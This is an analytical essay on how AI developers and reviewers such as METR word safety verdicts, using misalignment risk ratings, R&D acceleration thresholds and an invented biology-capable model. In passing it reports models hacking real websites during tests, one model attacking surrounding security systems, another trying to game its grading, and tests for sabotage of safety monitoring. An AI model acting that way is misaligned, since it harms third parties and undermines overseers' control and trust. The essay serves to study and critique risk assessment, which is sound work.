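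Anthropic mainly argues that its usual training methods are unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals, that its tests found no sign of such goals in Opus 4.6, and that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests. Anthropic thinks none of these points is enough alone, but that together they make the chance of such goals very low. It admits that its case is weaker for a model that misbehaves only in narrow situations, and it relies more on safeguards there.

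Much of the argument depends on a comparison with the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. Many people had used it, some for important work, without seeing serious warning signs, and Anthropic considered the new model similar in its training and abilities. Anthropic points out that it can't use this argument to show that all its future models will be safe. The argument works only if the previous model is similar and not dramatically less capable. Even then, a long series of small steps could lead to a model very different from the one people had the most experience with.

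The report does contain some numbers. For example, Anthropic wanted to check that its training tasks didn't reward a model for seeking power. It had no precise definition to check them against, so it asked Opus 4.5 to score each task from 0 to 100, where 100 was the most worrying. Apart from a few tasks where the scoring failed, none scored above 18. These scores are one model's opinion on a scale Anthropic devised for the purpose, so they can't be read as probabilities.

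In this verdict, "safe" means that the probability of harm is low, and Anthropic supports the claim with an argument rather than an estimate. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions of the report, with access to the unredacted text. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers the March version, METR found the evidence "generally clearly represented" but thought more analysis would help in places.

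### How people read words for probability

People who agree on a phrase can disagree widely about what it means. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, told an official that he meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. The official had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent, he recalled in "Words of Estimative Probability" (1964).

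The gap can be much larger for small probabilities. European guidelines give exact meanings to the words that describe how often a medicine has a side effect. In "Provision of information about drug side-effects to patients" (2002), Dianne Berry, Peter Knapp and Theo Raynor reported what members of the public thought the words meant:

| Word | Official meaning | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 1 to 10 per cent | About 45 per cent |
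| Uncommon | 0.1 to 1 per cent | About 18 per cent |
| Rare | 0.01 to 0.1 per cent | About 8 per cent |
| Very rare | Less than 0.01 per cent | About 4 per cent |

The average guess for "very rare" was at least 400 times too high.

Experts don't share a scale either. The UN's climate panel uses "very unlikely" for anything below 10 per cent, while American intelligence agencies use it for 5 to 20 per cent. A reader who knew only the climate panel's scale might think Anthropic would call a 9 per cent chance of catastrophe "very low", though Anthropic surely doesn't use the term that way.

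The seriousness of the outcome also affects how people read these words. In "Communicating environmental risks" (2011), Adam Harris and Adam Corner found that people gave "unlikely" a higher probability when the event was worse. A word in a report on catastrophic risk may therefore alarm readers more than its writer intended. But "very low" may falsely reassure a reader who thinks of a catastrophe as a one-in-a-billion event.

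A simple remedy is to print a range of numbers next to the word. David Budescu and colleagues tested this in 24 countries with sentences from climate reports, and found that readers came closer to the intended meaning when they also saw the numbers ("The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world", 2014). A developer that distrusts precise figures could still write "very low (between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000)", which is a wide range but rules out a probability as high as 1 in 20.

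### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic published its next verdict in April 2026, in the *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview. It rated the risk "very low, but higher than for" its earlier models. This rating doesn't show how much the risk had risen, so it might have doubled or increased tenfold.

In August Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low". Its new report covers its models as of 15 July, chiefly Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company intends to keep Model 2 for internal use.

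The August report sets out its reasoning more formally than the February one. Anthropic defines the risk as the expected catastrophic harm that its safeguards don't prevent, which makes it a residual risk. It divides misalignment into three kinds: misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour across many situations ("pervasive"), and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones ("context-dependent"). For each kind,

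risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm not prevented

Adding the three results gives the total. Anthropic fills in the formula with words:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability and harm | Would Anthropic prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | It exists, but expected harm is "low" | "Likely" |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | "Very unlikely" to exist | "Somewhat likely" |
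| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is "low" | "Likely" |

Breaking the risk down like this is useful because a critic can dispute one entry at a time. But readers have to turn the words into numbers before they can multiply them, and small differences in how they do this compound. For example, one reader might take "very unlikely" to mean a 1 per cent chance that pervasive misalignment exists, and "somewhat likely" to mean a 70 per cent chance that Anthropic would prevent the harm. The chance that such misalignment exists and Anthropic fails to prevent the harm is then 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.3 per cent. Another reader might choose 10 per cent and 55 per cent, which gives 0.1 × 0.45, or 4.5 per cent. Both readings are consistent with the report, but the second estimate is 15 times the first.

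The words also combine in ways that are hard to check. Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four weaker arguments. Two of them, based on its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones, support the conclusion that pervasive misalignment is "unlikely". The other two, based on its experiments in deliberately training misaligned models and its review of the training process, support "somewhat unlikely". Four weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. For example, if each had a 30 per cent chance of being unsound, the chance that all four were unsound would be 0.3⁴, or about 0.8 per cent.

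But the arguments aren't independent. Anthropic's first claim in the report is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to undermine oversight in secret. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic itself concedes many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. If there is a 10 per cent chance that it is false, and all four arguments would fail with it, the chance that none of them is sound rises from 0.8 per cent to nearly 11 per cent. Anthropic would then have no good reason to call misalignment "very unlikely", though the models might still be aligned.

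Anthropic separately rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". thezvi objects that the overall risk could therefore never have been better than "low", because a sum can't be smaller than one of its parts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic as nevertheless thinking that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". Perhaps Anthropic meant only misalignment that arises by itself, but readers have to guess because the ratings have no numbers attached.

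### What the change of rating means

Anthropic chose "low" to reflect increased overall uncertainty, and attributed the change to recent disclosures about models' behavior in cybersecurity tests. According to thezvi, Anthropic had unintentionally given its models internet access 141,006 times in one kind of test. Models hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic didn't notice until it reviewed its records after the events at OpenAI.

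The incidents are evidence, so The Next Web isn't quite right to describe the change as reflecting uncertainty and not new evidence. They may reveal little about whether a model has dangerous goals, but they show that Anthropic can fail to notice harmful behaviour for some time, and much of its case assumes that it would have noticed.

The change follows Aven's view of risk, on which weak knowledge makes a risk greater even if the best estimate stays the same. It also resembles a safety margin, since Anthropic's arguments supported "very low" and it chose "low", the next level up. The drawback is that one word now expresses both the estimate and the doubt about it. If Anthropic uses "low" again in its next report, readers won't know whether the risk has stayed the same or the estimate has risen while the doubt has shrunk.

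thezvi would call the risk at least "low" and is inclined to call it "medium", but admits that nobody has strictly defined these words, so the conclusion will be "kind of vibey". He also notes that a later chapter changes one of February's ratings from "very low" to "low" after the fact. A company should correct its past ratings when it learns more. But without a definition, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic changed its estimate or its use of the word.

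METR also reviewed the misalignment chapter, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Still, reviewers who see only the company's own report can find gaps in the reasoning but can't check whether the evidence is accurate.

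### A conclusion METR accepted and an argument it didn't

METR had been more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed another chapter of Anthropic's February risk report. There Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR examined the published argument and some material that Anthropic hadn't made public, and decided that the report didn't adequately support Anthropic's conclusion.

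Most of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the possible answers were too coarse, and Anthropic's framing of the questions could have affected the replies. METR's earlier research had shown that people answer this sort of question unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which makes more difference in a small survey.

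METR's other main objection was that Anthropic's argument concentrated on whether AI could fully automate research and missed the possibility that AI might greatly speed it up first. A model that did 80 per cent of researchers' work could be dangerous without replacing any of them completely.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone, but its own tests had since indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research by itself in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one.

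A verdict can be true without being justified. Some of METR's reasons became available only after the model's release, so they couldn't have justified Anthropic's verdict when it was published. The absence of public reports is fairly weak evidence, because a company that had automated its research might well keep quiet about it. METR's tests are better evidence, and they came from outside the company.

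Anthropic planned to revise the report in response to the review process, and METR wrote a second version of its review that took the expected changes into account. In that version, METR still found the conclusion inadequately supported. It also recommended a larger survey with more detailed answers, and other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning.

Anthropic's August report gives readers more information. thezvi describes a test called CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent, against 54.8 per cent for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent. Readers can dispute that estimate, but they can see that Model 2 scored about 22 points below it.

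### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The August report also considers whether AI has sped up Anthropic's research enough to meet the company's threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic concluded that it hadn't, but said it was "less confident in this assessment" than before because models were becoming too capable for its best tests. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) quotes the passage.

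The private version of the report was more equivocal. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In public, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

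METR's point is good. Anthropic's statement was consistent with its central estimate, but a reader would naturally imagine a figure such as 1.4. The 1.5 per cent gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the measurement uncertainty.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's threshold. The two findings are compatible because Anthropic treats the doubling as an early warning of a runaway acceleration, in which AI progress becomes at least a thousand times greater than normal within a year.

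METR published its own estimate on the same day. Anthropic had given METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and interviews with researchers. Most of the METR team concluded that by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, the team would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. An index that combines many benchmarks gave 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate could be from 1.1 to 2.9. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the recent speed-up to AI, also a subjective judgement.

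With so much uncertainty, the verdict depends on the standard of proof. Anthropic could reasonably say it hadn't shown that the factor exceeded 2, but it couldn't rule that out. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal opinion and hadn't seen the private evidence. A few days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected.

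METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check METR's estimate for themselves. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers speed up. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

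Even so, the dispute shows the value of a numerical standard. Because Anthropic had set its threshold at 2, METR could calculate 1.97 and explain exactly why the public wording was misleading. It could not have done this if the standard had been "very low". But the number measures the pace of research, and nobody has a method for converting a factor of 2 into a probability of catastrophe. Anthropic and METR still expressed their shared assessment of catastrophic risk in words, as "low".

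### GPT-6 Astra: safer than the last model

OpenAI doesn't use Anthropic's scale. When it released Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) summarised its case in seven main points. One is that Astra reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity, and another is that OpenAI has extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour. The other five compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT‑5.6 Sol.

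| Subject | Astra compared with Sol |
|---|---|
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Better |
| Alignment | Better |
| How well people can monitor its reasoning | Worse |
| Browsing and office work | Better |
| Difficult or dangerous requests | Better |

OpenAI has evidence for these comparisons. It tested both models' resistance to jailbreaks, with outside help. It also ran a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from its own programming work, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. Comparing two models on the same test can be informative even if neither score is accurate by itself, because a flaw in the test will often affect both scores.

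But the comparison doesn't show how much risk remains. "Half as many" could mean one flag in a million tasks or one in ten. The standard is also fairly easy to meet, because Sol attacked the surrounding security systems in 56 per cent of one set of tests.

Astra could misbehave less often than Sol and still be more dangerous, because its greater ability could make each mistake more harmful. Suppose, with invented figures, that Sol does something seriously wrong in 20 of every 10,000 tasks and Astra in 10, but each of Astra's mistakes does three times as much damage. The expected harm would then rise from 20 units to 30. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for this reason, but readers would need to know how much the safeguards reduce the harm to tell whether the total went up or down.

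There is also no obvious way to combine the comparisons into an overall verdict. A model that does better on four and worse on one isn't necessarily safer, because the decline might matter more than all the improvements. OpenAI discloses the decline prominently and says it takes the trend seriously, but it leaves readers to weigh the results for themselves.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI decided that Astra's did. The overview gives no probability of severe harm, before or after safeguards. The public case for Astra, as an ordinary reader sees it, rests on the claims that it is better than Sol in most respects and that OpenAI has added protections where it is more dangerous. Both claims could be true whether the remaining risk of severe harm was 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

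### Gemini 4 Argon: measured against levels and trends

In October 2026 Google assessed Gemini 4 Argon against the capability levels in its framework. Google can find a model's risk acceptable without estimating the probability of harm, so the verdict depends mainly on how Google interprets its test results.

Google does give figures for AI research. It found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, but that figure doesn't measure how much time people saved. A change that used to take an engineer two days and now takes ten minutes of direction still counts towards the 88 per cent.

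The better evidence is that Google's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate, which is hard to reconcile with a large, sustained acceleration. Argon itself scored above the trend. Google attributed this to more computing power and greater organisational investment, so for Argon the finding depends on that explanation as well as on the index. METR faced the same question at Anthropic, where it confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause of the speed-up.

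On misalignment, Google reported that Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, but that in rare cases during training it had tried to game its grading. The first result is more reassuring if the tests were numerous and varied. By the rule of three, 300 independent tests without sabotage would support a sabotage rate below about 1 in 100 under similar conditions. They would be much weaker evidence about conditions the testers hadn't thought of, and Google would still need to estimate how much harm one act of sabotage could do.

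## One model judged by every standard

Two standards can be worded differently and still lead to the same verdict on every real model. Applying every standard to one invented model shows whether the verdicts differ in practice.

The model is a chatbot with enough information about biology to help a novice make a known pathogen. With the safeguards its developer has added, the developer's analysts expect one severe attack, killing about 2,000 people, in 50,000 years of deployment. This is their best estimate, but they think the rate could be as high as one in 500 years if their analysis is unsound. The developer has set a limit of one such attack in 10,000 years. A rival already sells an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. The new model is also very good at medicine and should prevent about 1,000 deaths a year.

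| Standard | Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The limit, using the best estimate | 1 in 50,000 against 1 in 10,000 | Passes, at a fifth of the permitted risk |
| The limit, with a margin that covers the upper estimate | 1 in 500 against 1 in 10,000 | Fails, at 20 times the permitted risk |
| The British line for accidents with many deaths | 1 in 50,000 against 1 in 200,000 | Fails, at 4 times the permitted risk |
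| Added risk, given the rival's model | Most attackers could use the rival's model anyway | Passes |
| Benefits against expected harm | 1,000 deaths prevented a year, 0.04 to 4 caused | Passes |
| A strong argument that the risk is low | Depends on why the two estimates are so far apart | May fail |

The first two verdicts depend on how likely the analysts think their upper estimate is to be right. If they give it a 1 per cent chance, and the best estimate a 99 per cent chance, the average risk is about 1 in 25,000 and the model passes. If they give it a 10 per cent chance, the average risk is about 1 in 4,600 and the model fails. Both verdicts change at about 4 per cent, and few analysts could say with confidence whether the chance is higher or lower than that.

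Comparing the new model with the rival's doesn't avoid this problem. If nine out of ten attackers would use the rival's model anyway, the new model adds a tenth of its own risk. The added risk is 1 in 500,000 on the best estimate but 1 in 5,000 on the upper estimate, twice the developer's limit.

The benefits exceed the expected harm on either estimate. The legal scholar Keating argues in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm* that avoiding harm should come before providing benefits. If that means counting each death caused as equal to ten deaths prevented, the model still passes, by 1,000 to 40. If it means that nobody may put strangers in serious danger to help someone else, the number of patients helped is irrelevant.

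The last verdict depends on why the estimates differ a hundredfold. If the difference comes from one untested assumption, such as that each attacker will open only one account, a reviewer could fairly call the argument weak.

### What each framework would allow

The next table assumes that the model has reached OpenAI's High level for biology and Google's critical level for biological weapons.

| Document | Result | What the text doesn't settle |
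|---|---|---|
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | Probably release | Which estimate has to be "acceptable", and how much the rival's model counts |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Not settled | How small a risk counts as "sufficiently" minimized |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Not settled | What the "acceptable risk levels" are |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Release allowed, with a published explanation | Whether the argument is "strong", and whether the rival plays "a major role" |
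| xAI, Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | Not settled, at least for outsiders | The limit and the margin, which xAI doesn't publish |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably no release | How wide an "appropriate" margin is |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Not settled | How far the developer must reduce the risk |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Release allowed if the developer has followed its own framework | Which estimate the developer's limit applies to |

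None of these documents clearly forbids the release. The EU's Code comes closest, because it requires a margin that allows for mistakes in the assessment, and these analysts admit that theirs could be wrong by a factor of 100. But their best estimate leaves a fivefold margin, and the developer could argue that this is appropriate.

A company may also be stricter than its framework. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause development even when its policy doesn't require it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has now paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up. If Anthropic had built the invented model, patients would probably be waiting for it regardless of the results in the table.

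### Is the concept of safety inconsistent?

The inconsistencies in these documents could come from careless drafting or from the idea of safety itself. In "Safety is an inherently inconsistent concept" (2012), Hansson argued that the idea is inconsistent because people who want safety want less harm, a lower probability of harm and less uncertainty, and these aims can conflict.

The invented model shows how. Its developer is considering three changes:

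| Change | Best estimate | Upper estimate | Deaths in an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500 | 2,000 |
| Add a promising filter that nobody has used before | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 300 | 2,000 |
| Spend six months on further tests | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 12,000 | 2,000 |
| Replace several monitoring systems with one better one | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 500 | 20,000 |

The filter makes an attack less likely on the best estimate but leaves the developer less sure of that estimate. The tests don't change the model. They show that it is more dangerous than the analysts thought, but they also make the estimate more certain, so the model now meets the limit even with the full margin. The single monitoring system makes attacks rarer, but an attacker who defeats it can do far more damage because there is no other monitoring.

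*AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024), a philosophy paper, describes a similar conflict for the whole field. It compares AI developers to a rock climber who is bound to fall. Better equipment lets the climber get higher first, which makes the fall worse. If AI is certain to fail eventually, and safety measures let it become more powerful before it does, those measures do more harm than good. The argument depends mostly on the assumption that failure is certain, and there is little reason to grant it. But the paper is right that a lower chance of failure this year doesn't guarantee less harm in the end.

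Some definitions of safety contain standards that can conflict with each other. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016) defines safety as reducing or minimizing both the risk and the uncertainty of harmful events. The untried filter reduces the risk but increases the uncertainty, and the definition gives no way to weigh one against the other.

A strict Bayesian would average the estimates. If the upper estimate has a 5 per cent chance of being right, the average risk is about 1 in 8,400 with no change, 1 in 5,800 with the filter and 1 in 19,000 after the tests, so the filter is the worst option. If the chance is 1 per cent, the figures are about 1 in 25,000, 1 in 26,000 and 1 in 20,000, and the filter is the best. Averaging gives a single ranking, but that ranking depends on a probability that the analysts can barely estimate. Averaging also doesn't settle whether one attack that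 kills 20,000 people is worse than ten that kill 2,000 each.

"Inconsistent" still seems too strong for this. Fitness includes both strength and endurance, and training for one can reduce the other, but people don't conclude that fitness is a contradictory idea. A marathon runner and a weightlifter are fit in different ways, and there may be no answer to which is fitter. Likewise, there may be no answer to whether the model is safer with the filter. A contradiction arises only if someone insists both that there is a single ranking and that each aim alone determines it.

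### One meaning with many applications

The opposite view is that "safe" has one meaning, which people apply differently. The computer scientist Ladkin discusses a definition from Nancy Leveson's 1995 textbook, in which safety is "freedom from accidents or losses". Anyone who uses this definition has to specify what counts as a loss and how large it must be. On this view, OpenAI and California mean the same thing by "safe" and disagree only about which losses to count.

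ISO/IEC Guide 51 similarly leaves users to decide how much risk is tolerable. *Risk Analysis as Regulatory Science* notes that the third edition changed "unacceptable risk" to risk "which is not tolerable". The new wording still doesn't set a limit.

"Tall" means the same thing for a child as for an adult, but the threshold differs, so a tall child can be shorter than a short adult. Some evidence suggests that people use "safe" in a similar way. According to the abstract on the food-safety site barfblog, Boholm, Möller and Hansson studied everyday English in 2015 and found that "safe" often appears in comparisons such as "safer than", which they took as evidence against an all-or-nothing reading.

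Lawyers don't always follow everyday usage. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), which covers the regulation of automated driving, cites a law dictionary that defines "safe" in the absolute sense, as "out of harm's way", so anything weaker needs a phrase such as "reasonably safe". Loose usage can also cause practical problems. Dutch stakeholders in biotechnology may have had different levels of safety in mind when they heard the term "inherent safety", which, according to *Safe‐by‐Design*, makes it harder to agree on what is acceptable.

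The comparison with "tall" explains why two companies can set different limits. It doesn't explain the invented model's first two verdicts, which apply the same limit to different quantities. "Large" is a better comparison, since one city can be larger by population and another by area. It's reasonable to ask which city is larger, but nobody can answer without knowing which kind of size is meant.

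People using the same word, limit and method can also reach different verdicts because they know different things. Hansson points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that for a non-expert, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. The invented model's analysts have checked their own work and may give the upper estimate a 1 per cent chance. A member of the public who has to trust the analysts might reasonably say 10 per cent. They would then disagree about whether the model passes without either being mistaken.

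This kind of disagreement is manageable if it is clear which standard applies. American law has for decades used three standards of precaution, which Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, calls safe-level, feasible and cost-justified. They can require very different amounts of spending on the same hazard, but each statute normally adopts one, so a factory owner can find out which to meet.

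### What the field itself calls safety

All the standards in the first table concern one severe attack. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, think that this focus is too narrow, at least for AI safety as a field of research. They compare three ways of defining the field:

- The Safety Conception covers any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI.
- The Catastrophic Conception covers research on catastrophic harm from future systems.
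- The Engineering Conception covers research that uses the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that many researchers state the broad definition but use a narrower one in practice. Research on bias, privacy and misinformation clearly aims to reduce harm from AI, yet people in the field often treat it as marginal.

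They defend the broad definition on two grounds. First, it explains what existing research has in common, because most technical work uses present-day models and applies to harms of every size. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. Second, the broad definition should reduce harm more effectively, since it doesn't exclude any project or expert in advance. They warn that a narrow definition could let companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. They conclude that AI companies shouldn't have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

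The hypothetical model gives their view some support. Suppose its mistaken diagnoses kill 20 people a year, which the net figure of 1,000 deaths prevented already takes into account. That is 500 times the best estimate of expected deaths from an attack, and five times the upper estimate. Most of the frameworks would still concentrate on the attack. The usual defence of this focus is that a developer can correct scattered mistakes once somebody notices them, and it applies here too.

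Their second argument is weaker. They compare a field that ranks projects only by how much harm they are expected to prevent with fields that rank them under some restriction. The unrestricted field does better almost by definition, but no real field ranks its projects that well. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves observe that work on existing systems is easier to do and to assess. A broad field might therefore drift towards such work even when it doesn't address the larger danger.

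They consider a related worry, that catastrophic risks would lose priority. They answer that these risks would lose only their *automatic* priority and would keep whatever priority was justified on merit, which they suspect would be less than the field gives them now. Anyone who expects AI to become far more dangerous will suspect the opposite, and a definition of safety can't settle who is right.

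Even if they are right about research, it doesn't follow that a safety framework should cover every harm. A research field loses little by being broad, but a rule that can stop a release has to be narrow enough for people to apply. Their definition would also mostly exclude the question of who should be allowed to accept a risk on the public's behalf, because they regard power and legitimacy as largely separate from harm reduction.

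### Contradictory orders in one framework

A framework can contain several standards without contradicting itself, as long as it specifies how they combine. The developer must hold back the invented model if it has to meet every standard in the first table, but may release it if meeting one is enough.

On the upper estimate, the model is far above the developer's limit, but it may add little to the danger already posed by the rival's model. Google counts rivals' models as one factor among several and doesn't say when that factor should outweigh the others. Anthropic has a procedure for going ahead when a model adds little to the risk from rivals' models. OpenAI can relax its safeguards because of a rival only if the overall risk doesn't meaningfully rise.

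One clause might allow release if the risk is below 1 in 10,000, while another requires a margin for error. Staff who read only the first clause would release a model that staff who read the second would hold back. The EU's Code avoids this by requiring the developer to apply the margin before deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

**Caution and proportionality.** Google treats a model as having reached a critical level if it can't rule that out, but it also wants safeguards to be proportionate to the risk. An employee will conclude that the invented model needs more safeguards if they use the upper estimate, but that more would be disproportionate if they use the best estimate.

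Anthropic aims for benefits that outweigh the downsides for the world as a whole, and on the invented figures, delaying release by a year would mean about 1,000 more deaths. It also recommends that developers have a strong argument that the risk is contained. If the argument is weak, releasing the model would serve the aim but go against the recommendation. Neither binds the company in this case, so its executives would have to choose.

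A developer that promised both the lowest risk and the best-understood safeguards would have to install the untried filter to keep the first promise and leave it out to keep the second. This comes closest to a true contradiction, and it results directly from the conflict between probability and uncertainty.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) offers a solution by defining "acceptable" as meeting all safety constraints, as shown by a safety case. If one constraint required the upper estimate to be below the limit, the invented model would be unacceptable, regardless of the rival's model or the medical benefits. The rule is clear, but the choice of constraints matters a great deal, because a needlessly strict one could keep a useful medicine from patients for years.

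A developer that finds this too rigid could set an order of precedence instead. For example, its framework could state that the upper estimate decides unless the board publishes its reasons for relying on the best estimate. The invented model would then stay unreleased until the directors publicly accepted a risk that might be as high as 1 in 500.
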